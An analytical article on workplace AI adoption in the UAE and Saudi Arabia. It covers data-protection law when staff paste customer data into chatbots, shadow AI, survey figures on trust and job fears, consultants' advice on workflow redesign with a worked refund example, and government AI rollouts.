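Under the Saudi law, giving personal data to anyone other than the controller or its processor is a disclosure. The provider of the receptionist's free chatbot has no agreement to act for the hotel, so pasting in the email looks like a disclosure. The hotel can't defend it as serving a legitimate interest, because the email mentions a migraine. The law treats health data as sensitive, and that defence doesn't cover sensitive data. It might have applied if the email contained only a name and a noise complaint. The guest's consent would solve the problem, but a receptionist is unlikely to ask for it.

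With an approved chatbot, the provider can be a processor, so pasting in the same data need not be a disclosure. The hotel would still need a legal basis for using the data and for sending it abroad. Companies can deal with part of this by contract. Snap's *Saudi Controller-to-Processor Protection of Transferred Personal Data Standard Contractual Clauses*, an example of the standard terms, commits the company receiving the data to Saudi-level protection in countries that don't otherwise provide it. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the Saudi data authority issued a regulation on transfers abroad, along with several other rules, in August and September 2024.

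Like anyone who handles personal data, the receptionist must herself keep it confidential, even after leaving the job. The Saudi law also allows up to two years in prison for disclosing sensitive data, but only if the person meant to harm someone or gain from it, so pasting such data carelessly would not carry that penalty.

The UAE's general data protection law doesn't apply to health data that has its own legislation, so a hotel in Dubai may have different rules from a clinic. The UAE Government lists a separate 2019 law on information technology in health care. The general law also doesn't apply to companies in free zones with their own data protection rules, such as Dubai's financial centre. It took effect in January 2022, but companies have six months to comply from the day the cabinet issues detailed regulations, which are also meant to set the deadline for reporting breaches.

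### Shadow AI and the trouble with bans

*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. In the 2025 edition of its survey, BCG found that 63% of respondents in four Gulf states would use AI tools without authorisation. The worldwide figure was 54%, according to Zawya, a business news site. The 63% measures willingness rather than actual use. Some of these respondents will never need unapproved tools because their employer gives them a good one, and 81% of the Gulf respondents said their companies were rolling out generative AI.

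In late 2023 the Oliver Wyman Forum, the think tank of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, surveyed more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries. TradeArabia reports that 94% of the UAE employees who used AI said they may have exposed their company's data in public tools. "May have" is very broad, since it includes anyone who pasted in a draft and later wondered whether doing so had exposed data. At the time, few companies had an approved alternative.

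The consultancy Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders in 24 countries about AI. Communicate's *84% of Middle East firms have not prepared workers* reports that, according to the survey, the share of employees with approved access to AI rose within a year from under 40% to nearly 60%. If 60% of Al-Futtaim's respondents had approved access and 82% used AI at work every week, at least 22% of respondents, or more than a quarter of weekly users, would be using unapproved tools. However, the two surveys covered different people, and anyone in the 82% who uses AI only at home is not using shadow AI.

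Some of these workers may not know they are breaking a rule, or whether there is one. Aletihad's *KPMG* (2025) reports that 66% of UAE respondents to a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. The other third either had no policy or didn't know of one. The share was higher in the Henley survey, where 60% of workers said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they weren't sure.

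An employer that bans public chatbots can block them on its own computers but not on its employees' phones. If 1,000 people were using them and 63% carried on after the ban, 630 would be doing it secretly. They would be less likely to ask a colleague whether a customer's record is safe to paste, and much less likely to admit a mistake. Saudi and Emirati companies have to report a breach once they know about it, but if the employee keeps quiet, the company doesn't find out and the customer isn't told that her passport number is on an outside server.

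Still, the ban in that example stopped 370 people, which matters a great deal for some kinds of data. A hospital can't retrieve a patient's file once someone has sent it to an outside tool. The law holds the company responsible, not the employee, and a clear rule also helps a junior nurse refuse when a senior colleague tells her to "just put it in ChatGPT". These are good reasons to restrict what people may enter, but weaker reasons to ban AI for everything. A shop gains little by forbidding staff to ask a public chatbot for ten names for a summer sale. Forbidding customer data in unapproved tools, and providing an approved one that is just as easy to use, would remove most of the risk and much of the temptation.

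### Trust in answers, data handling and employers

People who say they trust AI may mean that its answers are right, that their data is safe with it, or that their employer won't use it to replace them. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A pharmacist may be happy to enter prescriptions into an approved system but still check every dose it suggests. A waiter may trust a system's answers and security but suspect that the restaurant bought it so it could employ fewer waiters.

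The survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country. Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution* reports that 65% of respondents in the UAE and 62% in Saudi Arabia were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% in the UK. The UAE figure is about one and a half times the British one, although the article's subtitle claims that trust in the region is double the British level. In the UAE, 25% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 21% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in the UK.

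A general willingness to trust AI doesn't show which of the three beliefs people had in mind. Another survey question is more relevant to interpreting their answers. In the UAE, 64% admitted to making mistakes in their work because of AI, as did 58% in Saudi Arabia. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of UAE respondents (65% + 64% − 100%) were willing to trust AI even though they had already made a mistake because of it. The overlap could be much larger.

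That may be reasonable. People who use a tool every day have more chances to make mistakes with it, and they may still think it worth using. They can report only the mistakes they noticed, so a high figure may partly reflect careful checking.

Shoppers in the region seem warier of AI's answers. Sameh cites a 2026 survey by Tabby, a payments company, of more than 20,000 people in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In it, 43% used AI to help decide what to buy, but only 30% fully trusted its recommendations. The 30% is not comparable with the 65% because it counts only full trust, but the survey shows that people can use AI without trusting it completely.

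Al-Futtaim's 36% figure is the closest thing to a measure of Gulf workers' trust in how data is handled. The other 64% may trust their employer's systems, or they may never have thought about where their prompts go.

### How many fear for their jobs

Recent figures on job fears in the Gulf range from about a quarter to two-thirds of workers. The highest comes from the Oliver Wyman Forum's report *300,000 Voices*, in which 67% of UAE employees feared losing their job because of AI. Al Bayan reported the UAE results on 5 November 2026. Abigael's figure of 85% for AI use among UAE workers appears to come from the same study, which had 5,285 participants in the UAE over several rounds. Although the headlines appeared in November 2026, most of the published results date from 2025.

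BCG's 2026 survey produced much lower figures. People Matters reports that 28% of frontline employees in four Gulf states, and 29% of managers and leaders, feared losing their jobs to AI. Pereira's *Only 23% of UAE workers fear AI, but office risks mount* cites a report by the recruitment firm Michael Page in which 23% of UAE workers feared AI.

As with confidence, much of the difference could come from how the question was worded and where analysts set the cutoff. The samples also differ. BCG's white-collar respondents and the professionals Michael Page mainly deals with may find it easier to get another job. Even a small risk may frighten foreign workers whose right to stay depends on their job.

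People can also expect AI to take over much of their work without expecting to lose their job. Dayanand reports BCG's finding that 60% of Gulf workers think AI could do at least half their job within three years. If that figure and the 28% cover the same people, at least 32% expect this and aren't afraid of losing their job. The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026) reports that about 66% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa believe AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys. That belief is about the whole economy, so a hotel clerk could share it and still suspect that none of the new jobs will be for hotel clerks.

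In a global study that People Matters describes, 65% of managers thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 36% to 56% of workers in other occupations. Managers usually know more about their company's plans, and they also decide whose work to automate.

Employees can fear AI and still trust their employer. The Oliver Wyman Forum found that 75% of UAE employees were satisfied with their jobs. If the figures for satisfaction and fear cover the same people, at least 42% were both satisfied and afraid. But employers had done little to reassure them. Only 26% of executives and 6% of frontline staff said their company had explained its vision for AI and kept employees informed of progress.

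The 6% is far below the 55% of Gulf frontline employees who reported clear guidance and support from leaders in BCG's 2025 survey, but the questions were about different things. A manager who shows a sales team how to use a chatbot has given guidance, but the team may still not know whether the company plans to employ fewer salespeople. The Oliver Wyman Forum also seems to have required both an explanation and regular news, and some companies will have provided only one.

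PwC found signs of the same uncertainty in the UAE, where 26% of employees felt confused about how AI could affect their work, compared with 21% worldwide. Yet 51% expected to have a large degree of control over how technology affects their work, compared with 40% worldwide.

### Whether staff use AI more when their leaders do

According to Al Bayan, adoption of AI is three times as high in organisations whose leaders use it regularly. The article doesn't define adoption. A threefold difference in weekly use, the most obvious measure, is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 82%.

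Let s be the share of workers whose leaders use AI regularly, and a the rate of weekly use among them. The rate among everyone else is then a/3, and the two groups together must produce the overall figure:

s × a + (1 − s) × a/3 = 0.82

a = 2.46 / (1 + 2s)

At least 73% of workers must have leaders who use AI, because the share of those workers who use it weekly can't exceed 100%. At that minimum, every worker with an AI-using leader would use AI every week, compared with a third of the others. If only half of workers had such leaders, the share of weekly users in that half would have to be 123%.

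This problem does not arise for daily use. One in three workers uses AI every day, so the formula becomes a = 1 / (1 + 2s), which gives a possible value of a for any value of s.

| Workers whose leaders use AI | Weekly use: with such leaders / without | Daily use: with such leaders / without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible | 50% / 17% |
| 73% | 100% / 33% | 41% / 14% |
| 80% | 95% / 32% | 38% / 13% |
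| 90% | 88% / 29% | 36% / 12% |

A threefold difference in weekly use is possible, because most Gulf leaders may well use AI. Zawya reports that in BCG's 2025 survey 90% of managers and 92% of leaders in the region used it frequently. But if 92% of Al-Futtaim's respondents had leaders who use AI, only about 91 respondents would have leaders who don't. Even in a random sample, the ratio could then be anywhere from a little over two to more than four. Only 53% of organisations encourage staff to use AI, so it is also doubtful that so many workers would describe their leaders as regular users. The threefold difference is therefore more likely to be in daily use.

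The analysts could also have compared odds instead of shares. If half the workers had leaders who used AI, three times the odds of weekly use would mean that about 90% of those workers used it weekly, compared with 74% of the rest. That gap is much smaller than a threefold difference in shares. Or "adoption" could mean what the organisation has installed rather than what its staff do.

Whatever the measure, the comparison doesn't show that leaders' habits influence their staff, because the kind of job people do could explain the difference. Suppose 55% of 500 office workers and 12% of 500 shop workers use AI daily. If 90% of the office workers and 10% of the shop workers have a leader who uses AI, daily use would be 51% among people with AI-using leaders and 16% among the others. That is about three times as high, even if leaders had no influence on their staff. A fairer test would compare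 people in the same kind of job.

The respondents presumably also reported on their leaders' use of AI. Someone who uses AI all day is more likely to recognise a chatbot's style in a director's emails, or to have talked to the director about AI.

Even so, leaders probably matter. A manager who uses AI knows which tasks it suits and has a reason to pay for a decent tool. Staff can also see that using it is acceptable, which helps in a company with no written policy. Sameh cites a 2025 study of 315 people in small and medium-sized hospitality businesses in the UAE, where support from top management was among the strongest predictors of the intention to adopt AI, stronger than how useful people thought the technology was. The businesses studied are close to Al-Futtaim's sectors, but the study measured intentions, and a hotel owner can support AI by paying for it without using it.

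Sameh also cites the consultancy McKinsey's finding that companies getting the most from AI were three times as likely as others to report strong commitment from senior leaders. This compares how common committed leaders were in the two groups, so it doesn't mean that committed leaders triple a company's chance of success. Most companies with committed leaders could still fall outside the successful group, which made up only about 6% of respondents. For example, if 48% of the successful companies and 16% of the others had committed leaders, about one in six companies with committed leaders would be in the successful group.

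Oliver Wyman's *A new chapter begins* reports that workers at companies that lead in AI are twice as likely to feel secure in their jobs during the change and three times as likely to believe in their company's future. The companies' success could explain this as easily as their leadership does, because a growing company can afford new technology and rarely needs to lay people off.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers also used chatbots more when their employers encouraged it, but many of those employers provided a company chatbot and training too. No study described here has changed managers' behaviour and then measured how their staff responded. A retail group could do that by giving an AI tool and a month's coaching to the managers of a randomly chosen half of its shops, then comparing how often sales staff in each half used the approved chatbot.

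## What business leaders in Dubai asked for

Four executives commented on the survey in Al Bayan's article of 22 October, and all four want companies to do more than buy AI. The article doesn't mention an event, and there is no known press release, so they probably supplied their comments in writing when the report came out.

Moza Omar Al Futtaim, the group's chief AI officer, said that successful organisations invest in their staff as well as technology. She wants employees at every level to have the skills and confidence to use AI, and a say in how it changes their work. A line under the headline also credits her with the view that getting employees ready for AI is a human challenge, not a technical one. That doesn't quite fit the survey, in which workers named data security most often as an obstacle, because keeping data safe takes contracts, permissions and software as well as careful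 people.

Lula Mohanty, who runs IBM Consulting in the Middle East and Africa, said that adopting AI creates real value for a business only when the company also redesigns its work, gives staff the right skills and builds trust. Ibrahim Al Jallaf, chief operating officer of Inception42, complained that most companies still put AI into ways of working designed for people and then wonder why the results are limited. He wants people who know the operations well to lead the redesign. Rima Semaan, who leads data and AI at Microsoft UAE, said employees often take up AI faster than their organisations prepare for it, so training and tools are no longer enough.

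Other sources support Semaan's point. Khurana writes in an article for Georgetown University that AI adoption in the Gulf is much lower among organisations than among individuals. Deloitte found that only 23% of organisations make at least moderate use of agentic AI.

The survey's published results cover training, confidence and leaders' habits, but don't compare companies that have redesigned their work with companies that haven't. The executives' advice on redesign therefore comes from their experience with clients, not from the survey's 1,143 answers.

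### What the advisers sell

Mohanty's advice closely matches her job. Her official IBM biography, *Lula Mohanty*, describes her job as helping clients change how they operate and retrain their staff. Al-Futtaim is one of those clients. In October 2025, IBM (2025) announced that its consultants had moved the group's car division to a new version of SAP, the software that companies use to run finance, stock and orders.

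Al-Futtaim is also a Microsoft customer. Microsoft's *Al-Futtaim advances customer engagement and speeds growth with Azure Databricks* (2026) describes how the group moved its systems to Microsoft's cloud and began using the Copilot assistant. Inception42, which most sources call Inception, sells software for redesigned work. Khaleej Times' *Inception, AppliedAI partner to build a unified advanced workflow platform for enterprises* (2026) reports that Inception is building a workflow platform with AppliedAI, another Abu Dhabi company.

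The contributors also do business with each other. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, Inception42's parent, according to UAE Perspectives. Shyam (2025) reports in *Abu Dhabi's Inception releases Agentic AI products for Microsoft* that Inception put seven products on Microsoft's online marketplace, including one for business processes.

Al-Futtaim also sells AI and staff training products. Al-Futtaim (2026) announced in February that one of its companies, Al-Futtaim Technologies, had become a reseller of ConvoZen, an AI system for contact centres, in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Zawya reports that it also resells iLearn, a staff training platform.

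Because of these ties, agreement among the four executives is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected people would be. The advice could still be right, since people who install AI for a living see many projects fail and learn why. But they see only the companies that hire them. A shop where a cheap chatbot worked well immediately has no reason to call IBM Consulting, so a consultant could honestly conclude that AI tools never work without redesign.

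The advice also means that the seller of a disappointing AI system can always blame the customer for not redesigning enough. A buyer can guard against this by agreeing in advance what the system should achieve, by when, and at what point to stop paying for it.

Some of the sellers' own advice supports this. On 14 October, at an investment forum in Sharjah, Semaan urged organisations to redesign a few processes and test them before going further. Maria Sanchez of Inception recommended setting accuracy standards beforehand and giving AI systems authority gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, Al Bayan reported. This advice is worth taking seriously partly because customers who follow it will buy more slowly from the companies giving it.

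A day earlier Elham Al Qasim, the chief data and AI officer of Majid Al Futtaim, had spoken at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. Her company runs shopping malls and stores in 14 countries and competes with Al-Futtaim in retail. She too thought that success with AI depends on people, but she saw the shortage among leaders, who have to decide what AI systems do, who is responsible for them and when to overrule them. According to Al Bayan, she also wanted leaders to shut down AI applications that achieve nothing, which none of the four comments on the survey advised.

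### A customer return, handled three ways

Workflow redesign means changing the order and division of tasks around AI instead of adding AI to the existing process. Suppose a customer emails an online kitchen goods shop to say that the lid of her new blender doesn't fit and she wants a refund.

| Step | Today | Chatbot added | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An employee reads the email | An approved chatbot summarises it | The customer describes the problem online, and software finds her order |
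| Check | The employee looks up the date and price | No change | Software compares them with the returns policy |
| Approval | A supervisor approves every refund | No change | Software approves recent purchases under 300 dirhams (about $80), and a supervisor decides the rest |
| Reply | The employee writes it | The chatbot drafts it and the employee checks it | Software sends a return label |
| Refund and stock | The employee enters both by hand | No change | Both update when a warehouse worker confirms that the blender has arrived |

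Say that a return takes 12 minutes of staff time today and that the chatbot cuts this to ten. In the redesigned process, 80 of every 100 returns are routine and take a warehouse worker one minute each. The other 20 go to a supervisor and take 15 minutes each, because they are the difficult ones. For 100 returns, the staff time is:

today: 100 × 12 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

chatbot added: 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours 40 minutes

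redesigned: 80 × 1 + 20 × 15 = 380 minutes, or 6 hours 20 minutes

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Al Jallaf's complaint. The chatbot speeds up reading and writing, which were a small part of the job. The customer still waits for the supervisor, perhaps until the next day.

They also show that a company could easily give AI too much credit. Ordinary software can check a date and a price, so the shop needs AI mainly to understand what the customer means by a lid that "doesn't fit", or to examine her photograph of it. Much of the saving comes from no longer requiring a supervisor to approve an 80-dirham refund, a rule the shop could have changed years ago without AI.

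In this design the software can approve refunds but can't refuse them, so its mistakes on routine returns cost the shop money, not the customer. If it could also refuse refunds, it would mistakenly deny some customers money they were owed, and many of them would give up without complaining. The 300-dirham limit caps the shop's loss on each mistake, although dishonest customers may learn to keep their claims just below it.

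Redesign costs more than a chatbot subscription. Someone has to connect the order, payment and stock systems, write down the exceptions that experienced staff know from memory, and test the result. If that took 600 hours, the shop would need to process about 4,400 returns to recover the time, since the redesign saves 13 hours 40 minutes per 100 returns. A chain with 2,000 returns a week would reach that number in just over two weeks, but a small shop with 50 a week would need 88 weeks, and by then the software might need replacing. Licences and repairs would add to the cost for both.

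### Whether redesign improves results

The best evidence is the trial by Kim, Kim and Koning, in which start-ups that studied how others had reorganised their work around AI earned much more revenue than the rest. The researchers assigned companies at random, so good management can't easily explain the difference. But they tested the effect of learning about redesign, rather than the effect of any particular redesign, and a minority of companies accounted for most of the gain. Start-ups also have fewer old systems to connect and fewer people to persuade than a car dealer with 17 years of records.

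In BCG's 2026 survey, workers were more likely to feel confident with AI at companies that were redesigning work or building new products around it. According to People Matters, BCG warned that high adoption won't guarantee business value without training, clearer leadership and changes in how people work. BCG sells advice on all of these. Its survey also can't establish that redesign made workers more confident, because companies that attempt it may differ from others in other ways.

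AI vendors report much larger gains. Microsoft says the jewellery chain Chow Tai Fook uses more than 400 AI agents to support over 24,000 employees, and puts the efficiency gain in core processes at more than 70%. That could mean staff do 70% more work per hour, which would cut the time per task by about 41%, or that each task takes 70% less time, which would let them do more than three times as much work per hour. Microsoft also reports that sales conversion, the share of shoppers who buy something, improved by "up to 57%", which is the best result and not the usual one. With that improvement, a branch that used to sell to 20 of every 100 visitors would now sell to about 31.

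Al-Futtaim has redesigned part of its own car business, using AI to work out which Toyota and Lexus owners may want a new car from their mileage, maintenance history and visits to its websites. The system then sends them an advertisement or prompts a salesperson to offer a test drive. AI therefore changes whom the salesperson calls, rather than just helping write the message. Microsoft's account of the system includes no figure for extra cars sold.

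Companies can also gain from AI without redesigning anything. The assistant that made customer support agents more productive mostly suggested answers to people doing the same job as before. That contradicts the strong form of Mohanty's claim, that adoption alone creates no real value. A badly designed process can also do harm, as the set procedure for using Copilot did at Gap.

Khurana cites a 2025 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 95% of business AI projects brought very poor returns. The executives would probably blame old processes. Weak products or badly chosen projects could produce the same result. So could impatience, since a project that will pay off in its third year looks like a failure in its first.

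Surveys of Gulf companies are unlikely to settle the matter soon. McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* includes only 108 organisations that use AI across its sector groups, 22 of them in consumer and professional services. If half of those 22 had redesigned their work, a comparison with the other half would have a margin of error of about 42 percentage points.

### What redesign could mean for staff

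Redesigning a process can make jobs unnecessary, which a chatbot that saves two minutes here and there rarely does. At the chain with 2,000 returns a week, the new process frees about 273 hours each week, or nearly seven full-time jobs.

Himanshu Shrivastava, Al-Futtaim's head of technology, told Microsoft, "We're not embracing AI and technology to replace people," and said the aim is growth. The group has some capacity to keep that promise because it fills some vacancies with existing staff. A smaller retailer with flat sales would have fewer jobs to move seven people into.

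The work that remains is also harder. Under the old process, an employee who dealt with an angry customer might have had four easy returns before the next one, but now every case is a dispute, a missing receipt or a possible fraud. New employees no longer get simple cases to learn from, and the company will eventually need some of these employees as supervisors.

Speakers at the Sharjah forum predicted that every employee would manage a group of AI agents. Semaan said staff would give the agents tasks, monitor them and verify their work. If a shop assistant were responsible for 200 automatic refunds a day, checking them all at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. She would either have no time for customers or take the blame for decisions she had never seen. Her employer could avoid this by asking her to check a sample and letting her switch the system off. If the new role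 carries more responsibility, she could also reasonably expect more pay.

### What companies and governments are doing

Al-Futtaim had started on much of this before the survey came out. Its guide to adopting AI lists individual learning plans, bootcamps for leaders, "AI Weeks" and workshops on AI agents. Each division has senior AI champions, and Shrivastava described summits every six months where leaders explain what the group is doing with AI and why. The guide also lists redesigning workflows as a challenge for large companies, which is consistent with the group's advice to others.

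The published figures cover enrolment and hours of AI learning. They don't include how many people finished a course, passed a test or changed how they work. The group's head of human resources also gave Al Bayan an "AI learning index" of 73%, which reflects hours of learning relative to the number of employees. The roughly 43,000 hours recorded in 2026 come to about 65 minutes for each of the group's 40,000 employees, so an index of 73% would fit a target of 90 minutes per person, although he mentioned no target.

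Abu Dhabi's government is working on a larger scale. UAE Perspectives' *Abu Dhabi Government Rolls Out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 35,000 Employees* (2026) reports that 26,000 more civil servants are getting Copilot, which brings the total to 35,000 in 27 government bodies. The rollout includes hands-on training, but people with access may not have learned to use the software well. Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Its Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced in February that Inception will help by supplying AI for back-office work, beginning with procurement and personnel. Microsoft and Inception, two of the three companies that contributed to Al-Futtaim's report, are therefore also selling AI to Abu Dhabi's government.

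Microsoft has also planned to train 100,000 UAE government employees in AI. Many more people can enrol in a scheme of that size than learn something from it. If 100,000 people register, perhaps 60,000 attend, 40,000 finish and 30,000 could pass a practical test at the end. If 18,000 of those could have passed it before the course, the scheme has taught 12,000 people. Organisers can measure this only by testing people before and after the course.

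The UAE's federal government has set itself the harder task of using AI agents across half of its operations within two years. Its success will depend heavily on how officials measure that half. In a government with 100 services, for example, the ten busiest might handle 90% of applications, with the rest split equally among the other 90. Officials could meet the target by putting agents into 50 of the quieter services, but those agents would handle fewer than 6% of applications. Starting with the ten busiest would cover 90% of applications but leave officials 40 services short.

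Counting by applications would better reflect what the public experiences, but it would also push officials to automate the busiest services first, where a fault would affect the most people. Semaan's advice to redesign a few processes and test them fits badly with a two-year deadline for half of a government. The deadline also leaves little time to train the civil servants who will have to notice an agent's mistakes.
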